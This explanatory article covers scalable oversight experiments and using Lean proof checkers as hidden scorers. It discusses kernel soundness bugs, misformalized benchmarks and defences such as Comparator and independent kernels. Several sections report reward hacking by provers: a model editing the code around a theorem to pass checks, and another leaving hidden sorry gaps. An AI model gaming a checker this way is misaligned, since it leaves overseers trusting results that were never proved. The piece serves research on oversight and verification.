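# Machine-checkable tasks as ground truth for oversight experiments beyond human competence

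## Why do oversight experiments run out of trustworthy answers?

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully evaluate unaided. These methods are needed because developers train language models by having people rate or compare outputs, then training the model further towards what the raters preferred. That works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for a reviewer to judge whether the program follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. In the example from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), someone has to grade a model's answers as it learns to identify which laws a company has violated from hundreds of pages of records.

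Researchers have proposed many oversight methods. In debate, two models argue for different answers before a less capable judge. In assisted critique, one model points out flaws in another's work so that a person can rate it better. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes the shared goal of these methods as enabling weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. Testing whether a method achieves this is hard because someone must know the right verdicts to score the supervisor's, and the methods are meant for tasks on which people do not know them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts this among the field's fundamental difficulties, since humans, by definition, struggle to evaluate performance on the tasks that require scalable oversight.

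Experimenters get around this by using a substitute task whose correct answers they already have. They hide those answers from the supervisor and use them only for scoring.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used models as both supervisor and student. They first fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. This model then labelled a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels. That copy's score, called the strong ceiling, is what the student would have scored if it had been trained on error-free labels.

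The usual summary of the three scores is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 would mean that the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's score, and 0 would mean that the student scored no better than the supervisor. PGR is negative if the student scores below the supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) compared training recipes on BoolQ, a question-answering benchmark. One recipe left the student at 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%. With a ceiling of 89.9%, that is a PGR of about −0.11.

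This calculation uses correct answers to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, and to score all three tests. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that nobody would have such labels in the situation they care about, where superhuman models do work that humans cannot evaluate. In the same footnote, they note that they looked at correct labels while improving their methods, so they could have unintentionally tuned the methods to the test. To guard against this, they held back GPT-4, the largest model in the study, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

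### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) described an earlier design that involved people, starting from the example of GPT-3 and medical advice. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies and could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated them. Cotra wanted to know how people who understand less about illness than the model does could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had got it.

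Her proposal, sandwiching, uses a model that is more capable at a task than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. The first group tries to train or use the model to match what the experts would have produced, without their help. She sketched three projects. In one, people who cannot code train a model to write short functions, and their model competes with one trained by software engineers. In another, people who know little economics or physics train a model to answer long questions about those subjects. In the third, people fluent in only one of two languages train a translator. These trainers might have assistant models that explain technical terms, or they might divide the problem among themselves.

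*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, which simplified the proposal in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced live experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other, QuALITY, asks about short stories of some 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each task had five participants and 100 questions per condition, and the assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chat model. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

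| | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of the assisted people | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

So a person and an unreliable model did better together than either did alone, and still fell short of the experts. The numbers come with some caveats, most of which Bowman and colleagues raise themselves. They dropped one participant per task for being too good: the two scored 84% and 89% unaided, above the model, which leaves nothing to sandwich. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, and so spared participants the hardest part of real oversight, which is deciding without any such feedback that a method has become reliable. (The feedback does not seem to have taught them much. Accuracy with the model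 rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.)

On 84 of the MMLU questions, the assisted participants' combined vote reached 99% confidence, the maximum the scale allowed, but it was right on only 81% of them. Without the answer key, neither the participants nor the experimenters would have had a dependable way to tell that nearly one in five of these answers was wrong.

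### The limit set by the best expert

Bowman and colleagues describe the experts' evaluation in a sandwiching experiment as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. This limit is harmless while the model is clearly worse than the experts, but their mistakes start to matter once it catches up. Suppose specialists write the answer key to a set of yes/no questions and get one in ten wrong. A model that answers every question correctly then scores 90%, while a model that has learned to reproduce the specialists' answers, errors included, scores 100%. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the second model was better supervised and would have no way to discover the mistake.

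GPQA is a set of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question reached 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the right field reached 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Sandwiching needs this gap between the groups, but it also relies on the experts for correct answers, and they got many questions wrong. The usual remedy is to filter the questions. GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, keeps 198 that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it removes the questions that defeated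 the experts, which are the ones researchers would want for an experiment on superhuman models.

Answer keys written by people can be unreliable even in mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. In June 2026, Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

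Cotra anticipated this limit, and in an appendix to her post she considers what to do when a model is better than all humans at something like picking stocks. She first assumes that techniques which worked for overseers at several levels of ability should keep working when the model moves from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. That is reasonable for a small step, but it is the assumption one would like to test. She also suggests giving assistants to both experts and ordinary people and comparing the models they train. Agreement would be encouraging, though two groups with the same assistants can share the same mistake. Her third idea is to train one stock-picking model on feedback from assisted analysts and another with hindsight about which prices rose, then compare them. This doesn't require any analyst to have known the answer in advance, because the market supplies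 it.

### Checking an answer that nobody could find

Waiting for the market takes a year and gives a noisy result, but some tasks have a verifier (or checker), a program that immediately and mechanically decides whether a submitted answer is acceptable. For example, finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 2,021 takes some trial and error, while checking 43 × 47 takes one multiplication. If the number is a six-hundred-digit product of two large primes, no known method on an ordinary computer would find the factors in any useful time, but checking them still takes one multiplication. An audience member at Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gave the similar example of secret signing keys, which are very hard to generate although everyone can verify them.

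Programming and mathematics offer richer cases. A test suite runs a submitted program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A proof assistant, such as Lean, lets people or models write proofs as code and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. It doesn't need an existing proof to compare against or a method for finding one. The quality of the marking therefore no longer depends on the ability of the best available solver, and the same checker can mark the work of a weak model and of one that outclasses every mathematician. Mechanical marking doesn't remove that dependence by itself, because a program that compares submissions with an expert panel's answer key repeats the panel's mistakes.

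### What "beyond human competence" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three situations, and a checker helps differently in each.

Calling a task "beyond human competence" may mean that no human can find the answer, as with factoring a six-hundred-digit number. Such a task can still pose no oversight problem. A patient person could multiply two proposed factors with pencil and paper, so a human supervisor would need no special method to oversee a model that proposed them.

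"Beyond human competence" may mean that no human can *check* the answer unaided. Examples include a million-line program and machine-checked proofs too long for people to read. Cotra suspects that even top Go players could not reliably recognise some of the good moves made by the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. This is the situation that worries people about superhuman systems, and only a machine checker can provide a trustworthy score in it.

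A task may be beyond human competence only in the sense that nobody *taking part in the experiment* can find or check the answer, although others could. Sandwiching works this way, and sometimes the limitation is artificial. The QuALITY participants, for example, could have read the story if they had been given half an hour. Such experiments are cheap, and they show how a supervisor copes with not knowing the answer, but we can only infer from them whether the same supervisor would cope with answers that nobody can check.

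*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies an overseer that has a full description of the computation but is too weak to run it. The paper leaves to future work the case in which the overseer also lacks the description, and so could not do the task even with unlimited time. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert. Experts supply complementary labels, which rule out a wrong option without identifying the right one, and the method uses many of these labels to estimate a system's accuracy without a full answer key. The estimate still depends on each expert being right about what to exclude.

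### Overseer or hidden scorer

One use of a good checker is to accept an AI system's work only if it passes the check. Max von Hippel's *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* argues for this approach, whose name Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined. The AI system must deliver its program with a proof that the program has certain stated properties, and a proof assistant checks the proof. Von Hippel argues that the guarantee depends only on the checking software, not on the model's good intentions. He acknowledges that the program may do harm in a way nobody thought to specify, that the model may hack the checker, and that many tasks have nothing to do with code. In a shorter letter, *Proofs, Not Prayers*, he adds that the approach will not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. Writing the specification is extremely hard even for experts, and he thinks the research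 program is probably untenable until someone makes it easier. *FormalJudge* (2026) tries to automate specification for AI agents. Language models break a person's stated intent into small constraints, and the formal tools Dafny and Z3 check whether the agent complied. This makes the logic solid, but the result still depends on a language model's interpretation of what the person meant.

The other use is to test a different overseer. This requires a held-out verifier, a checker that only scores the experiment and whose verdicts the supervisor and the student never see. The experimenter chooses a task with a dependable checker but doesn't run it until training is over. A weak supervisor labels or judges the strong model's answers as best it can, and the student trains on those labels. The experimenter then runs the checker to count the student's correct answers. A separate copy of the student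 may train on correct labels to supply the strong ceiling, provided that nothing from that copy leaks into the main experiment.

When the checker is the overseer, an omission in the specification can let a dangerous program through, and training rewards a model for finding one. When the checker is a hidden scorer, an error distorts a measurement. The student gets no reward for fooling the checker because it never receives the verdicts, although it may still happen to give a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Unlike an overseer, the experimenter can also pick tasks for which the specification is easy to write.

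Cotra's own proposal suggests an objection to that freedom. She excluded Go because the win/loss signal is enough to draw out a program's full ability, and she wanted "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write down an adequate automatic signal. Proofs and programs with good tests are similar to Go in this respect. But an experimenter can choose not to use the signal, just as the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment choose not to consult a doctor. A supervisor that can't follow a proof and has no tool to check it is in the same position as one that can't assess medical advice. Fuzziness is harder to imitate. Because a proof is either valid or not, judging proofs gives a supervisor no practice with requests whose author hasn't yet worked out what a good answer would be.

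## How does a proof assistant check a proof, and how far can its verdict be trusted?

A hidden scorer is useful only if its verdicts are right. For mathematics, the scorer is usually Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, accepts or rejects each finished proof.

Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programming sense. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 has the type "2 + 2 = 4". To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the theorem. This takes no mathematical insight and works the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

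### From a statement to a verdict

Two small theorems about the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) show the steps:

```
theorem right_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl

theorem left_zero (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

Each theorem begins with its formal statement, which here means that the equation holds for every natural number *n*. Everything after `:=` is the proof.

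Lean's library defines addition by two rules. Adding 0 to *n* gives *n*, and adding *k* + 1 to *n* gives one more than *n* + *k*. The first theorem restates the first rule, so Lean can check it by computation. It reduces *n* + 0 to *n*, finds *n* on both sides of the equation, and accepts `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

`rfl` does not work for 0 + *n* = *n*. Both rules depend on the number to the right of the plus sign, which is now the unknown *n*. Lean cannot determine whether *n* is 0 or one more than another number, so neither rule applies and the computation stops. The proof needs induction. For zero, 0 + 0 = 0 holds by computation. For the next step, suppose that 0 + *k* = *k* (the induction hypothesis, `ih`). By the second rule, 0 + (*k* + 1) is one more than 0 + *k*, so the last line of the code adds one to both sides of the hypothesis to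 get the result.

Lean would reject an inadequate one-word proof even if the theorem were true. An experimenter who scores with Lean learns whether a particular proof works, but a failed proof doesn't show that the theorem is false.

The kernel checks a translation of the script above, produced by a much larger part of Lean called the elaborator. The elaborator works out what the notation means (for example, which kind of addition the plus sign stands for) and runs the tactics, which are commands such as `induction` that construct a proof. The result is a proof term, an expression in Lean's core language that leaves nothing implicit. For the second theorem, this term applies the induction principle for natural numbers to a proof for zero and a function that turns any proof for *k* into a proof for *k* + 1. The kernel checks the type of each, checks that they fit the induction principle, and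 confirms that the whole term has the type 0 + *n* = *n*.

Because of this division, a tactic can be long, badly written or a language model's guess without endangering the verdict. If it builds a faulty term, the kernel rejects the term. The Ethereum Foundation describes what can still go wrong in a post on verifying cryptographic software. A bug in the elaborator would not let anyone prove False, but it could lead the kernel to verify a valid proof of something other than what the author intended. (False is Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Everything follows from it, so anyone who gets a proof of False past the kernel can "prove" any theorem at all.)

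### Placeholders, axioms and compiled code

Lean's verdict always depends on some assumptions, which a careless reader can miss. An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing steps, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof. Lean warns about a `sorry` in the theorem itself. But if the `sorry` is in an earlier result that the theorem uses, the editor still puts its blue double check mark beside the theorem, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference.

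Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a proof depends on, directly or through other results. Lean tracks these dependencies automatically, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, and comes with three axioms that are known to be consistent with one another. For an ordinary proof, the list should contain only those three or be empty. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof or a result it relies on is incomplete. Any other name means that someone has added an assumption, and the theorem can be trusted only as far as that assumption can.

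One kind of extra axiom has a legitimate use in proofs that rest on a long calculation, such as working through thousands of cases, which the kernel can do only slowly. The tactic `native_decide` runs the calculation as compiled code, and the kernel accepts the result without checking the calculation. This is much faster, but the proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on every faster version that somebody has substituted for a library function. If a faster version disagrees with the official definition, someone can use the disagreement to prove a false statement. Up to version 4.28, all such proofs listed the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, Lean adds a separate axiom for each calculation.

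In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits shows a very short, invalid proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The proof exploits a fault in a function that extracts substrings, which was present in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The firm found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review tool. The fault was not in the kernel, and the axiom report reveals the exploit. In the Lean community's chat archive (2025), Kim Morrison had already pointed worried mathematicians to that report, adding that Mathlib, the community's main library of formal mathematics, does not allow `native_decide`. An experimenter can easily adopt the same rule.

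### Checking proofs from an untrusted source

Lean's developers distinguish between honest and malicious proof attempts. Honest authors make mistakes but want a valid proof, and for them the check mark and the axiom report are enough. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, regardless of the model's objective, and lists "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for the strictest checks.

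Such caution is needed because Lean is extensible. A submitted file can define new notation or new tactics, and tactics are programs that can do anything on the computer while Lean runs them. A hostile file could change how Lean reads the theorem's statement, slip an unchecked result into the list of proved ones, or tamper with the Lean installation. The tool lean4checker guards against the cruder tricks by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. But it relies on the stored files being well formed, and it starts only after the hostile code has run.

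Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for these cases. The experimenter first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file that the prover cannot edit. Comparator then builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any harmful code, and exports the finished proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format of that data, runs the proof through one or more kernels, and confirms that the theorem in the submission matches the one in the trusted file, so a valid proof of an easier theorem fails. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and Comparator's own code. At least one of the kernels must also be free of whatever bug a bad proof exploits, and the statement in the trusted file has to be the right one.

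Several people have written kernels of their own that can do this second check. Chris Bailey's nanoda is an independent implementation in the programming language Rust, while the official kernel is in C++. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is in Lean itself. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), it runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and can check the whole of Mathlib. Since it is a Lean program, one can also prove theorems about it, and the paper reports a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. Anyone can submit a further kernel to a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean's developers (2026) gave the reason for wanting many of them: when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. (A disagreement still needs a look. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page warns that the site reports every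 failure of nanoda as "rejected", whether nanoda refused the proof or failed for some other reason.)

### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

From the start, Lean's designers were thinking about soundness bugs, which let a proof assistant accept a proof of something false. According to Carneiro, they wanted a leaner kernel partly because of periodic reports of unsoundness in Rocq (formerly Coq), an older proof assistant, and they advertised Lean's simpler foundations and multiple checkers as protection against such bugs.

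Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to make Lean's own kernel accept a proof of False, and the developers released a fix on 22 July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), the trick works only if a malicious program runs in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. People who used Comparator were safe.

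They were not safe from the next bug, which let Lean accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody has settled it in nearly a century. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, number 14576. The developers had a fix ready within an hour.

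De Moura then wrote a postmortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. When a user defines a new data type that nests inside another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. This auxiliary type omitted parameters that the definition mentions but never uses, and the kernel never checked the expressions supplied for them. An expression that made no sense could therefore go undetected and lead to a proof of False. Ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks those expressions, but a program could bypass that stage and pass the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura stresses that this was a mistake in the implementation and that Lean's underlying logic is unaffected. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator did not protect against the bug, since the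 bad definition survives the export.

Kumar's file also passed a version of a second kernel, nanoda, that was one week out of date, even though nanoda did check the spot that the official kernel missed. That version had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had just fixed. The nonsense in Kumar's proof was in an expression that the official kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. The third kernel, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its code for such data types is a port of the official kernel's and has the same gap.

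De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. That is fair for accidental errors, because the same accident is unlikely to happen twice, but a prover can deliberately combine a known bug in each kernel. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced together because models had become good enough to find them.

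In August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) listed twelve changes to the kernel and its surroundings. Five of them fix definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, and two of those five affected people who relied on Comparator without an external kernel. Eleven days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) described further faults. In one, the kernel incorrectly determined whether an expression was a proposition. In another, it stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that let the order of comparisons change their results. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the second fault using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits for it. A third fault was in the software underneath the kernel, where a counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

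The kernels fared differently on these bugs:

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz "disproof") | Accepted | Accepted by an outdated version, through a separate bug | Affected |
| Misjudged propositions | Accepted | Accepted | Believed unaffected |
| Stored comparisons | Accepted | Rejected | Not reported |
| Counter overflow | Vulnerable | Unaffected | Not reported |

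No kernel has been free of bugs, and in August nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel, even though it is an independent implementation. But for each bug the developers report on, at least one up-to-date alternative kernel would have caught the problem, which is a good reason to run more than two.

The episode also qualifies the idea that Lean's kernel is small. In the Lean community's chat archive (2025), Carneiro complained in May that the list of operations built into the kernel for speed kept growing, and that this had led to two soundness bugs. The official kernel uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic on large numbers, and the August release required a newer version of GMP because older ones can give wrong results in rare cases. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* makes a similar complaint after the Collatz affair, but concedes that Isabelle and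 many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

Most of the bugs take a deliberately crafted input, which an honest prover has almost no chance of producing by accident, so they are unlikely to distort an experiment's scores when the prover is honest. And because a proof is a file, an experimenter who has kept the submissions can check them all again after a fix and correct the scores, which is rarely possible with human judgements. The bugs are a more serious problem when the prover has a reason to look for them.

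### What training does to a weak check

Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If the model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a file, training strengthens anything that gets a file accepted, including cheating.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe how this happened to them at the Chinese company Meituan. They were training a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs when, around the 80th training step, the share of successful attempts suddenly shot up. Their checking software confirmed that the file compiled and that the target theorem still had its original definition. But it let the model edit everything around the theorem, including commands and helper definitions, and the model had learned to cheat there. The team wrote a program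 that analyses the structure of each submission and rejects the tricks they had found, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. They then had both versions of the model attempt the same 1,024 training problems and applied the checks one after another:

| Proofs that pass | Flawed reward (step 100) | Repaired reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
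| No known tricks either | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The cheating model scores far better than the repaired one on the original checks but far worse on the strict check. The original checks therefore inflated the scores and would have led anyone choosing between the models to pick the wrong one. The repair was only partial, since almost three in ten of the repaired model's proofs that passed the original checks failed the strict one. The figures in the bottom row are estimates, because the team's program looks only for forms of cheating they already knew about.

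Such habits can persist after training, as they did in another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. It tended to use `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a result that might help. When `apply?` doesn't complete the proof, it should leave a visible `sorry`. Under certain conditions it didn't, so files with incomplete proofs compiled and passed a scan for the word `sorry`. DeepSeek disclosed the problem in its technical report, according to Vamshi and Yang (2026) in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They tested the model on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition, and ran the axiom report on every proof that compiled. They compared plain sampling, where the model writes a fixed number of complete proofs, with a tree search that first proposes intermediate steps and then makes more attempts at the promising ones.

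| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Sampling, 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of samples seemed to solve five more problems before the audit, but one more after it. These are small numbers from single runs, and Vamshi and Yang don't claim that tree search causes the cheating. More attempts give a model that already cheats more chances to do so. The same audit found no cheating proofs from the other two provers they tested, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover.

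The model did not need a bug in the kernel in either case. The kernel accepted DeepSeek's proofs because it is supposed to accept `sorryAx`, and one extra command per proof exposed them. It is more worrying for oversight experiments that Vamshi and Yang did not train the model, so it presumably learned the habit in earlier training. Hiding a checker's verdicts from a student removes the reward for fooling the checker during the experiment, but it does not remove tricks the student has already learned from Lean elsewhere, which would produce false passes in the student's score.

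### Has the trust problem only moved?

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* raises a more general objection, that machine-written proofs only move the trust problem. People who could not judge a model's argument now have to trust the system that checked it.

A proof assistant moves trust from the prover to the kernel, a separate and far smaller program. The kernel doesn't learn, and it applies the same rules to every proof, including those no human will ever read. *Type Checking in Lean 4* sets out what users of an external checker still have to trust: that Lean's logic is sound, that the checker's developers implemented it properly, and that the compiler or interpreter for their programming language works. Specialists can examine each of these without starting again whenever a new model comes out. Lean's developers count more than 9,000 public code repositories that depend on it,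 so a bug found in anyone's work leads to a fix for everyone. A language model's assurance that its proof is correct has no comparable safeguards.

The reply is weaker against a prover that searches for bugs, because exploiting a kernel error is then no longer a rare accident. In September 2026, two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on how far this could go. One of them expects that within a year somebody will post a flawed AI-written Lean proof of an apparently significant result, and that the proof will pass Comparator. For him to win, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine the proof, and the flaw must go undetected for at least 48 hours. The flaw may lie in Lean or in a subtly wrong statement. He argues that a lot of money is going into training models on tasks with automatic checkers, and that such training reliably produces models that cheat.

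His opponent, who writes Lean extensions for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating models, but he is betting on the reviewers. Comparator's export gives them inert data that they can inspect in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to look odd in at least one of them. For example, if one writes the malformed definition from the Collatz "disproof" as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the kernel is involved.

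Even if he wins, that would be of little help to an experimenter with thousands of proofs to score, since no expert will spend two days on each. The experimenter can run Comparator on every proof, with several current kernels and a ban on extra axioms, which leaves the experts free to examine the surprising successes. None of this protects against a mistake in the trusted file. If the statement there differs in meaning from the original problem, every kernel will correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

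## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean's kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement in the file. That statement is usually someone's translation of a problem from ordinary mathematical prose, and the kernel doesn't check the translation. A translation that changes the problem is called a misformalization. It can let through a valid proof of the wrong theorem, or make a problem that is easy on paper impossible to prove in Lean.

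### Subtraction that stops at zero

Subtracting a number and adding it back should change nothing: *a* − *b* + *b* = *a*. Here are two ways to state this in Lean:

```
theorem int_version (a b : Int) : a - b + b = a
theorem nat_version (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a
```

The first theorem is true for all integers. The second is about natural numbers, which include no negative numbers, so Lean's subtraction returns 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, then 2 − 3 is 0, and adding 3 gives 3 instead of 2. The second theorem is therefore false and has no valid proof, but Lean accepts the statement without an error. Adding the hypothesis *b* ≤ *a* would make the theorem true.

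Lean has such conventions because its functions must return a value for every input. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the square root of a negative real number. Experienced users add conditions to exclude these cases, but a translator can easily forget one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks on which day, from 1 to 6, *t*² − 12*t* + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The formal version uses natural numbers, so 4 − 24 becomes 0, the total is 180, and the right answer can't be proved.

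The conventions can also make a wrong claim provable. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a model that translates 3/2 = 1.5 without specifying the kind of number. Lean assumes natural numbers, for which division rounds down, so the model ends up with a valid proof that 3/2 = 1.

### Hypotheses that contradict each other

Suppose a theorem assumes that *x* is both less than 0 and greater than 0. These assumptions yield a proof of False, from which any statement follows, so the theorem holds whatever its conclusion is. The kernel correctly accepts it, but the theorem is empty because no number satisfies its assumptions.

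Errors in real benchmarks are harder to spot. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, included one from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist about an infinite word in the letters *a* and *b* with minimal period *N*. The formalization expressed "minimal" by stating that no number smaller than *N* is a period. But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word in Lean, and the hypotheses contradict each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives False from this contradiction in a few lines, without using any combinatorics. The maintainers have since corrected the statement, but before then any scorer would have accepted that proof as a solution to the Olympiad problem.

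### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Some of their automatic checkers try to prove that a statement is broken, by finding numbers that refute it or by deriving a contradiction from its hypotheses. Others look for risky operations, such as subtraction of natural numbers, and report a finding if they can't prove from the hypotheses that the operation is safe.

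Across 13 released variants of the benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in all, the checkers produced 4,833 findings. The paper's abstract and results table count 398 of these as mechanically certified (one passage gives 399). The team also collected faults that take human judgement to recognise. The main types are as follows:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A theorem about some prime *p* does not require *p* to be prime | *p* = 1 gives a trivial proof |
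| Missing part | The problem asks for an inequality and the cases of equality, and the formal version keeps only the inequality | Easier than intended |
| Wrong kind of number | Natural numbers in the question about days | Unprovable |
| Contradictory hypotheses | The CombiBench problem assumes that 0 is not a period, although 0 always counts as one | Anything is provable |
| Error in the source | A textbook-style problem swaps two variables in its solution formula | A faithful translation is wrong too |

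Their taxonomy also covers scoring loopholes, such as extra axioms, and decay over time. Lean and its library change quickly, so old files stop compiling, and people who repair them may change their meaning. At least five versions of miniF2F are in wide use, and papers often don't specify which one was tested.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) documents another mismatch between that benchmark's formal statements and the original problems. Some contest problems ask for an answer, but their formal statements already contain it, so the prover only has to confirm it.

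The 4,833 findings across 10,318 problems do not show that almost half of the problems are faulty. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same formalizations split differently, so the same 74 findings count twice. Several checkers can also flag the same problem. Many findings are only warnings, and 13 of the 55 ProverBench warnings that the team checked by hand were false alarms. Of the 398 certified findings, 199 are extra axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. The count also misses some faults, because a program that looks for risky subtraction won't detect that a translator dropped half of the question.

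The effect on scores is clearer, though the test was small. The team took 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable and corrected the statements by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved 3 of them and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2, where neither had solved any before. Unprovable problems lower a prover's score, while statements that are too weak raise it. The provers' pass rates fell when the team switched from ProofNet to a version in which people had repaired such weak statements. Both kinds of fault can occur in one benchmark and partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the problems are sound.

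One of the audit's examples seems mistaken. A ProofNet exercise concerns a linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space, and the Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the theorem needs this condition. But the theorem holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms, so the translation is more general than the exercise but still true.

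### How much does expert review catch?

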